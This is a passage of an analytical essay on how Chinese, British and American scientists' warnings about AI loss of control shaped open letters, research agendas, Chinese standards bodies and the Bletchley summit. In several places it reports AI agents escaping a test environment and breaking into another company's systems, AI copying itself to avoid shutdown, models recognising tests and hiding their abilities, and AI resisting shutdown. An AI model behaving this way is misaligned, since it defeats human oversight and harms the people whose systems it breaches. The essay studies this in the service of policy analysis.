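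A dean at a Chinese university has much to lose by contradicting the government. Xue, for example, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But a warning about loss of control no longer contradicts the official line. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI.

Tsinghua has also publicised its professors' warnings. A week after *Science* published a paper on extreme AI risks that Xue had co-written, his school posted a full translation (Tsinghua University, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章*, 2024). I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute for AI governance that Xue heads, publicised the warning about existential risk that he and Zeng gave on Capitol Hill in April 2026. However, a dean who privately rejected the idea could still sign for the prestige and the foreign contacts.

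Zhang and Zeng's signatures on the extinction sentence are more informative than some others because they signed in May 2023, two months before the earliest official warning about control in MIRI's collection, when they had less assurance that signing was safe. Signing the superintelligence statement may also have carried some risk, because a worldwide ban would stop Chinese companies too, although it would set the leading American companies back further. Even a signature that carries little risk is useful evidence of what the Chinese government tolerates, so foreign officials would have reason to worry if deans suddenly stopped signing.

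Signing the extinction sentence required nothing of a Western laboratory. A chief executive who did not believe it could still gain a reputation for responsibility by signing, or impress investors with how powerful the product might become. Signing the superintelligence statement, by contrast, would have meant condemning the company's own plans. Comparing the letters these executives signed with the ones they avoided therefore gives better evidence of their priorities than any single signature.

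But a refusal does not prove disbelief. A chief executive may fear a catastrophe and still think that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. A signal of belief works only if believers are willing to send it, and here the sacrifice may be too great even for them.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, fits this reading. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, and write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei signed this one, but he risked fairly little by doing so, because it did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan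 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Ordinary employees may have seen more risk, since nearly a quarter of the early signatories kept their names off the public list. Their signatures would have been more convincing if they had accepted the risk of being named.

Actions can require a greater sacrifice than signing any letter. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause meant losing research time in a race with other labs. But it was prompted by an incident rather than a letter, and OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

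An independent academic with a permanent post risks little by signing except the scorn of colleagues, and that risk shrank once Hinton and Bengio had signed. The first few names on a letter therefore count for more than the thousands that follow. The Future of Life Institute announced that the superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of its first month, but most of these show only that the warning was popular.

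The organisers of the extinction and superintelligence letters also wanted to create "common knowledge", so that people who were worried would know that respected experts were worried too. This purpose does not depend on signing being a sacrifice. It could help an official who already takes the risk seriously but is afraid of looking eccentric. That official would still need guidance on what to do, which a letter short enough for rivals to sign can seldom provide.

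### A paper with an argument

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a much fuller case to governments in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first released in October 2023 and published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford presented the paper as a message to politicians before an AI safety summit. Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Zhang and Xue at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law.

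The paper describes how people might lose control of AI systems. Developers train these systems with a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they want, and the training data cannot cover every situation. A system may therefore learn to pursue a goal that nobody intended. If it were capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to other servers so that nobody could switch it off. People might lose control even if no system schemed against them, because companies and armies that paid people to check every AI decision could lose out to rivals that did not, and so gradually hand over control.

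"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" calls on technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The IDAIS signatories at Oxford asked companies for the same fraction in the same month, but several people put their names to both texts, so the two endorsements are not independent. The paper also proposes that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, which would let people who disagree about the pace of progress support the same law. It says governments should be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. Until such rules exist, it asks companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

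Co-writing a paper puts a scientist's reputation at more risk than signing a letter, because critics can attack each step of the argument and a scientist who defends a bad one loses standing. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" had 25 authors, which reduced the risk to each. They included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who presumably relied on colleagues for the technical claims. The group called it a "consensus paper" but acknowledged in the abstract that researchers do not agree on exactly how the risks arise or how to manage them.

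None of the laboratory heads who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Academics write most papers in *Science*, so the laboratory heads' absence alone means little, but the paper also called for spending and legal liability that their companies would have had to bear. The authors closest to a leading developer were Jeff Clune, an adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who joined the company after the paper was written.

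### An agenda for research

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) leaves out policy and seeks agreement among researchers on technical problems. It mainly calls for more funding, arguing that "accelerated investment in research is required" to keep up with commercial progress in AI. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the April 2025 meeting that led to the paper. A planning committee of eight, including Xue and Zhang, wrote a draft and revised it after participants had commented. Zeng also contributed, as did researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

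The second edition followed a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, joined the steering committee. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei are listed as contributors for the first time, along with two people from the research academy under China's industry ministry. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended both meetings. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union sent officials, but neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency or from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

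The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release, with society's ability to cope with failures as a small part of control. In 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute made this "societal resilience" a fourth area, because a growing number of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The new edition also has a companion report on AI agents, whose ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

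The second edition also presents loss of control as closer. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to trust, and companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI. The edition calls on researchers to define clear red lines for such behaviour, a task that the red-lines campaign had left to others. It also concedes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability.

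Contributors gave their views as individuals and gave up little by agreeing on research. The Consensus argues that rivals can share safety research without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do. An engineer at Huawei who dismissed every extinction scenario might still want better tests for AI agents because, according to the 2026 text, doubts about reliability are holding back sales. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies fear a catastrophe, but better evidence that researchers in both countries are developing common standards for testing AI, which Haas's definition requires.

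Singapore's government has done the most with the Consensus, but officials from its technology regulator helped write both editions, so its support does not show that outside scientists changed its mind. The exchange also depends on the government's interest. As late as January 2026, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said officials were still assessing whether a second exchange was necessary (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*).

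Singapore's government is investing more than S$1 billion in AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), and some of this will fund work on responsible AI. No public source appears to link that budget to the Consensus.

No other government or funder appears to have said that it chose projects from either edition, though the organisers hoped for this. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, an invitation to a workshop on the first edition, promised participants influence over priorities that "will guide funding and policy decisions across the world". A call for grant proposals that borrowed the Consensus's categories would be good evidence that the Consensus had guided funding. In the clearest use so far, supporters of the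 red-lines call cited the first edition to support their campaign.

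## How Concordia AI and Chinese scientists reach the Chinese government

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that policy ideas often reach China's leaders mainly through academics. Several professors who have signed warnings about AI catastrophe also advise ministries or run state-funded institutes. They may be bringing the concern into government, or officials may be using them to speak to foreigners. Much of the evidence comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers and takes part in the process it describes.

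### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, a former investment banker, founded and runs Concordia AI. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore, calls Concordia AI a social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. The profile doesn't name the organization's funders or clients. It would help readers to know both, because Concordia AI reports on institutions it also works with.

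In China, Tse advises the World AI Conference, the country's main annual AI event, and sits on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium of Chinese companies (GovAI's *Brian Tse*). Abroad, he helps steer the exchange behind the Singapore Consensus. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia AI's work on Track Two talks and has helped write the international scientific report that Bengio chairs (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*).

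Some of Concordia AI's work brings foreign arguments into China. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, it hosted a forum where Bengio appeared with Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen. Its most practical advice to Chinese companies is a framework for managing severe risks, which it wrote with Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory and released in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the framework's early-warning indicators and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological misuse, deception and self-replication, which developers can test their models against. A companion report gives the results of such tests on 18 leading models. The framework is similar to Western companies' policies, so a Chinese engineer can apply their idea of a danger threshold without knowing about the movement that inspired it. But the framework is only a guideline, and companies can ignore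 it.

Concordia AI also explains Chinese policy to foreigners. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published its 31st regular brief in October 2026 and covered new standards, draft laws and export controls that autumn. The organisation also publishes an annual report on AI safety in China and runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported, based on the platform's results, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

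Concordia AI is what Litfin called a knowledge broker. Its work is more valuable if Chinese officials take AI catastrophe seriously, so it has a reason to look for signs that they do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* suggested that an official's repetition of a slogan about "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology showed he was worried about loss of control. But the China analyst Rebecca Arcesati points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

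Concordia AI's newsletter also reports evidence that weakens its case. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's dates and translations are generally useful, although it seems to have been wrong about British officials signing the Beijing statement. Its inferences about what Chinese officials fear need more caution.

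### A safety institute without a staff

The scientists' clearest success at home is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents China in AI safety exchanges abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating one in China. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Yao and Zhang publicly asked that July for an institute that could join the growing international network.

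Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and some put up websites that presented them as the Chinese institute. The government avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA, which launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also includes two research bodies under the industry ministry. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models and helps write standards.

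Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among its leaders, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, introduced it to foreign audiences. All four have signed IDAIS statements, so people who warned of catastrophe in closed meetings now represent China in official exchanges. This is close to what Haas meant by institutionalisation.

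But the new institution had few resources. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat. Some of its members test AI models, but the association has shown few signs of wanting to test or regulate anything in China. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

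The English and Chinese versions of CnAISDA's launch document also differ. The English version asks scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks for early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The English phrase is close to the wording of the Venice IDAIS statement from five months earlier, and both texts ask for agreement on red lines. Scientists who had helped write the Venice statement probably reused its language in the launch document. This shows that they kept their position when they gained a semi-official platform, but not that anyone else in government had adopted it.

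Members of the network do not always agree with their foreign colleagues. When Fu introduced CnAISDA in a newspaper article, she disputed Bengio's warnings about open models, which anyone can download and modify. She accepted that these models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also makes problems easier to find. Her position suited China's leading developers, many of which release open models.

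### Zheng Nanning and the Politburo

An expert who lectures at a Politburo study session speaks directly to the Communist Party's 24 top officials. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured in April 2025 at only the second Politburo study session on AI. The official summary of the session mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

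Zheng spoke publicly at the World AI Conference three months later. According to Concordia AI, he said that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

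Zheng may not have told the Politburo the same thing. The public has seen only a summary of the session, and safety took up one slide of his later talk. He may have persuaded the leaders, or their summary may have made him feel free to raise the subject. Zheng had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before, so he had probably not signed the earlier international warnings. Velikhov, by contrast, already knew many American scientists when he advised Gorbachev. Zheng's talk is good evidence that concern about loss of control has spread beyond the scientists who attend international meetings, but it doesn't show how he came to share it.

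### Committees and standards

Expert committees are a slower but better documented route to policy. Xue chaired the committee that produced the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Zeng also sits on a national AI governance committee.

TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has become more important since then. It answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, and has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported that the first version already covered frontier risks, including that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans.

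Sheehan and Singer examine the 2025 revision in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The revision's drafters wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote a Chinese commentary on the revision, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. The drafters also used "loss of control" to describe the spread of knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists. That is a fear of misuse, so counting how often the phrase appears would exaggerate official concern about AI escaping human control.

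The framework does not bind companies, but it can lead to binding rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out the framework. Standards for labelling AI-generated content later took effect. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, though Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report is mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks.

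The acknowledgements in the 2025 revision include research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a cyberspace research institute and a technical centre of the regulator among the contributors to the 2026 version. These records identify institutions but not who wrote particular passages. To connect an IDAIS signatory with a sentence about loss of control through process tracing, researchers would need drafts or interviews with the drafters.

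The spread of company commitments is easier to trace. In May 2024 AI developers at a summit in Seoul promised to define the levels of risk at which they would act. In December CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance released a Chinese set of safety commitments, which 17 companies signed. Two CAICT employees have signed IDAIS statements, and Tse advises the alliance on safety, so members of the network were well placed to help. However, the 2025 update did not define the "frontier" risks that it asked companies to prevent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

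### The World AI Conference

At the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July, scientists can talk to officials in public and in private. Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the opening speech in 2026. In 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session explicitly about safety. Yao, Bengio, Xue and Hinton took part, and the head of CAICT warned that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Safety was more prominent that year than before, though Concordia AI counted only 16 forums on AI safety and governance, compared with 15 in 2024.

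Hinton had unusually good access during his 2025 visit. With Yao and others, he met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. He also told a vice minister of science that AI must remain under human control, and the vice minister gave the standard reply that China valued both development and safety. The official summaries do not show whether they discussed catastrophe in detail.

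The science ministry sponsored a session on AI and science at the 2026 conference, which Zhou's laboratory ran. Long and Wang (2026) covered it for the ministry's newspaper in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, quoting Bengio on the dangers of misuse and Gao Xinbo, a Chinese university president, on systems that could find the gaps in their safeguards and practise "strategic deception". An official newspaper had therefore published a warning from the international safety field in the words of a Chinese scientist.

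On the evening of 25 July 2025, IDAIS scientists in Shanghai called for an international body to coordinate red lines. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference the next morning (Geopolitechs, 2025), but the timing is weak evidence that the scientists' call prompted his proposal. A government is unlikely to draft such a proposal overnight, and the two ideas have little in common. Governments signed the organisation's founding agreement at the 2026 conference. According to the Chair's Statement that Jiemian published, the organisation will help developing countries build, use and govern AI. The statement does not give it any power to inspect frontier models or enforce limits on them.

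### What officials have put in writing

The official texts below come from different parts of the state and have different audiences. *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is the full text from the 2024 conference, and *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) is the full text of Xi's speech. The latest version of the framework is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

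| Date | Text or speaker | What it contained on control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | AI should always be under human control | Singer and colleagues |
| 18 July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | People must be able to press a "stop button" | MIRI |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | AI should be controllable; no mention of losing control | Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office |
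| September 2024 | TC260 framework, first version | AI might become self-aware and seek control | Concordia AI |
| April 2025 | Summary of the Politburo session | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Testing and emergency response; no mention of losing control | Geopolitechs |
| September 2025 | TC260 framework, second version | Humans keep the final decision; emergency shut-off mechanisms | Sheehan and Singer |
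| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech | Governments should "forestall loss of control" | Xi |
| July 2026 | Chair's Statement | AI must always remain under human control | Jiemian |
| September 2026 | TC260 framework, third version | Self-improving AI might outrun human control | TC260 |

The language has become more specific, but unevenly. The 2024 declaration and the 2025 action plan say less about losing control of AI than the ambassador did in 2023. In July 2024 the Communist Party called for an AI safety oversight system in a passage on threats such as pandemics, but it did not name the AI risks it had in mind. An official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy.

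Xi had referred to loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. Arcesati writes that his July speech was the first time he is known to have used the term specifically for AI. She is not convinced that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. Xi was also making a diplomatic case, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

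### Whose words they are

In July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He cannot have got the idea from the IDAIS dialogues, which began three months later, but he could have got it from individual scientists. Zeng had signed two open letters about AI by then, and he briefed the Security Council at the same meeting, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Ambassadors normally bring prepared speeches, so Zeng's briefing probably did not influence Zhang's speech, though earlier advice from Zeng or others might have.

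Zhang also asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". The Politburo's 2025 summary uses similar wording, and Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement repeat its list of monitoring, warning and emergency response. This list need not have come from the Venice scientists, who proposed emergency preparedness in September 2024. Zhang had used the basic idea a year earlier, and it is ordinary language for disaster management.

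The idea that AI safety is a global public good seems to have reached the Venice group's statement from China. A Chinese report from July 2024, with Xue as lead drafter, described AI safety this way, and two months later the Venice group used the same idea in the title of its statement. Premier Li used similar words to promote wider access to the technology when he told the 2025 conference that AI itself should be a public good. Chinese officials had their own reasons to speak of public goods, and Xue's group may have chosen the term because it would appeal to them.

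There is a stronger case that TC260's first framework borrowed from IDAIS. Six months before it came out, the IDAIS group in Beijing had drawn red lines against AI that copied itself or sought power, and the framework includes both dangers. But both were already common in the international literature, and the framework also includes self-awareness, which the Beijing statement does not. Huang Tiejun and his colleagues had written about the "uncontrollability of consciousness" in 2021, so the drafters may have taken the idea of self-awareness from Chinese scientists who were worried about AI before IDAIS existed.

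The clearest borrowing is in the third framework, from September 2026, which draws on Xi's July speech. Its preface repeats phrases from the speech almost word for word, including a list that runs from "intelligent connectivity" to "joint creation and sharing", and refers to the four questions he put to his audience. Officials copy text this closely when they want to follow an authority, and they have not copied anything from the IDAIS statements in this way.

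But the preface also includes a warning that Xi did not give. TC260 wrote that AI's self-improvement might "exceed human anticipation and control", which closely resembles Zheng's warning about human "forecasts and control" a year earlier. This suggests a link, although translation may exaggerate the similarity and other experts use similar terms. MIRI also found that the framework covers industry reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities during tests and escaping containment. A general preference for "controllable" technology would not produce such a list. TC260 must have followed recent safety research, though it could have read company reports without help from the scientists' network.

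The action plan, Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement contain none of the scientists' most distinctive proposals. They do not mention red lines, ask companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety or require developers to prove that a model is safe. The Chair's Statement does ask "global leading AI enterprises" to act with prudence, but most of the leading companies are American, so this places little burden on China.

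### Persuasion or permission

Two explanations could account for this record. The first is that scientists changed how officials think. In this account, a small group in China became concerned about AI catastrophe in the late 2010s, gained confidence from foreign colleagues and then pressed for domestic institutions. Singer and colleagues broadly support this explanation. They call CnAISDA a significant victory for the group and suggest that its members may be influencing China's leaders.

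This explanation fits the growing technical detail of TC260's frameworks and the fact that Yao and Zhang asked for a safety institute before China had one. It does not explain why the institute received so little money and power, or why the state has adopted the scientists' vocabulary much more readily than their demands. It also does not easily explain the timing of Xi's speech, since leading Chinese scientists had been giving much the same warning for at least three years. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* doubts that academic debate has much influence on policy. The TC260 document that warns about loss of control still describes promoting AI development as the first priority.

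The second explanation is that the state allowed scientists to speak because their warnings served its diplomacy. China was not part of the original network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presented CnAISDA as a way to take part in international discussions. Singer and colleagues also think this was the government's main reason for backing it. This explanation also helps explain the timing of Xi's speech. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in DigiChina that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns.

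However, in 2025 the strongest language appeared in a text for domestic readers rather than one for foreigners, which suggests that the aim was not mainly diplomatic. The July action plan, which appealed to other countries, did not mention losing control of AI. Two months later, TC260 discussed that risk in a framework. Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, partly because the committee released it during a domestic cybersecurity week. Diplomacy also doesn't explain why Chinese scientists were worried before the warning was useful to their government.

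The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations better than either alone. Scientists and engineers seem to have supplied much of the technical content, especially in TC260's frameworks, while political leaders decided when to emphasize it and how much it could cost Chinese companies. This roughly matches Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union. It is uncertain, however, because nobody outside the government knows which scientists its leaders listened to. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. They could hold that view and adopt every precaution in the frameworks without accepting the scientists' belief that AI might end in catastrophe.

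## How far scientists changed British and American policy

The British and American governments announce appointments and publish many of the resulting documents, so their advisers are easier to identify than China's. Both countries have also changed leaders since 2023, which tests whether concern about AI catastrophe outlasts the politicians who first accepted it. Britain is the best example so far of warnings about AI changing a government's policy. Even there, investors and political advisers did much of the persuading, and company executives had early access to the prime minister.

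### Britain changes course

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and accountability, and planned no new legislation at first. The white paper mentioned existential risks from artificial general intelligence as an example of "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team would monitor. Officials knew about the idea before that spring's best-known warnings, but gave it little priority. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, dates concern about catastrophic risks in Britain to around 2012, when companies such as DeepMind in London began to make impressive progress.

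In April the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Sunak had not publicly acknowledged such a threat before, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*.

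The one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out six days later, so it cannot have prompted Sunak's change of language. But all three executives signed it, and they may already have made the same argument to him in person. The statement could have influenced Sunak's announcement in June that Britain would host a global summit on AI. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" about the warning. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on Inforrm, a blog about media law, that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

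On 18 June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce and report directly to him and the technology secretary. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. In May the government had linked the taskforce to better public services as well as to safety. The emphasis on safety therefore grew after the government had committed the money.

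Hogarth already feared an AI catastrophe when he took the post. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". By September his advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher. Sunak also listened to Henry de Zoete, a former Conservative political adviser who advised him on AI, and Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research. Clifford helped to prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, and had arranged a meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI before Sunak became prime minister.

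Of these five, only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers, and the others were closer to Litfin's knowledge brokers. Bengio's place on the board is the most direct link between the British government and the scientists who founded IDAIS that autumn. The IDAIS statement appeared on the eve of the summit, too late to matter much.

Sunak had other reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and the government had already said in its March white paper that Britain should lead the international conversation on governing it. These were reasons to hold a summit, but they could also have led to one on jobs, copyright or medical research. The influence of the brokers and scientists better explains why he chose catastrophic risk.

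### The argument over who set the agenda

Critics saw the same appointments as evidence that a small group had captured the government. Crooked Timber, a blog written mainly by academics, introduced a series on the summit by saying that AI safety had grown from "a hobbyist interest of a few small communities" into a well-resourced influence on policymakers. It contrasted the distant dangers discussed at the summit with errors that had already deprived people of state benefits. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch later made a similar complaint in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which takes long-term risks seriously but argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

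Critics also objected to financial ties between AI companies and Sunak's circle. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) reports that DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak sought official advice in 2025 on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, and openDemocracy has criticised Clifford for joining the same company. The investment is good evidence that DeepMind's founders had access to one of Sunak's advisers. The later jobs are weaker evidence about 2023, because nobody has shown that either man expected them then.

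Defenders thought that somebody had to start. Hogarth said when he took the post that AI safety had been under-resourced even as AI became more capable. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. Before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, acknowledged complaints about a "narrow cast list", but in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* he gave Sunak credit for attempting global leadership. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, he pointed to the senior politicians and executives who had come, though he thought the event would have looked strange to anyone who didn't believe that technology companies ruled the world.

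The critics were right that a small number of people, many of whom knew one another, set the agenda. That does not make the warning false, and Haas's theory predicts that a small network can have this kind of influence. The more serious problem is that the companies gave up so little. Britain adopted the scientists' concern and set up a body to test models, but it did not introduce licensing or a minimum level of spending on safety. A government acting mainly on the advice of AI companies might have made much the same choices. Quartz reported at the end of the summit that some people wanted governments to go further and faster on oversight.

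### Bletchley and the spread of the idea

Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation, but he kept it, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended. Gill judged that Sunak had survived the controversy, helped by Elon Musk's comment that China's participation was "essential".

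The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and they were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

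"Alignment with human intent" is a phrase from AI safety research that diplomats would be unlikely to arrive at on their own. The declaration's call for countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation repeats the language of Britain's March white paper. The text combines the researchers' account of the danger with the British government's existing view of what to do about it. It doesn't mention extinction or red lines, and it imposes no duty on any country or company. It does call fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", contrary to the critics' picture, but its agenda for further work covers only frontier AI.

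China's agreement is poor evidence that the summit changed minds in Beijing. Its ambassador to the UN had asked for a "stop button" in July, and the declaration required nothing that China would have found difficult. Sunak also kept China out of the part of the summit on access to models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the European Union and ten company participants at the second day's session on testing, but not China. Companies said they would give governments early access to their systems, but Perrigo (2023) wrote in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that "details were light". Governments also agreed to commission a scientific report chaired by Bengio.

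The idea of a government AI safety institute spread faster than any rule. A week before the summit, Sunak announced the "world's first AI safety institute", which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. On the summit's first day, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would have one too. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) presents this as a sign that Washington did not want to cede leadership to Britain. In Gilardi's terms, the American decision looks more like competition or emulation than learning. Vice President Kamala Harris also resisted Sunak's emphasis, arguing in a speech in London that week that existing harms, such as a faulty algorithm that causes someone to lose their health care, can be existential for the person affected.

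About a year later, ten such bodies belonged to an international network, according to a post by the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In the post, the institute also discusses defining "red lines" and deciding how governments should respond as AI approaches them. Scientists had proposed specific red lines at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing earlier that year, so the institute's staff may have taken the term from them, but it was already common among AI researchers.

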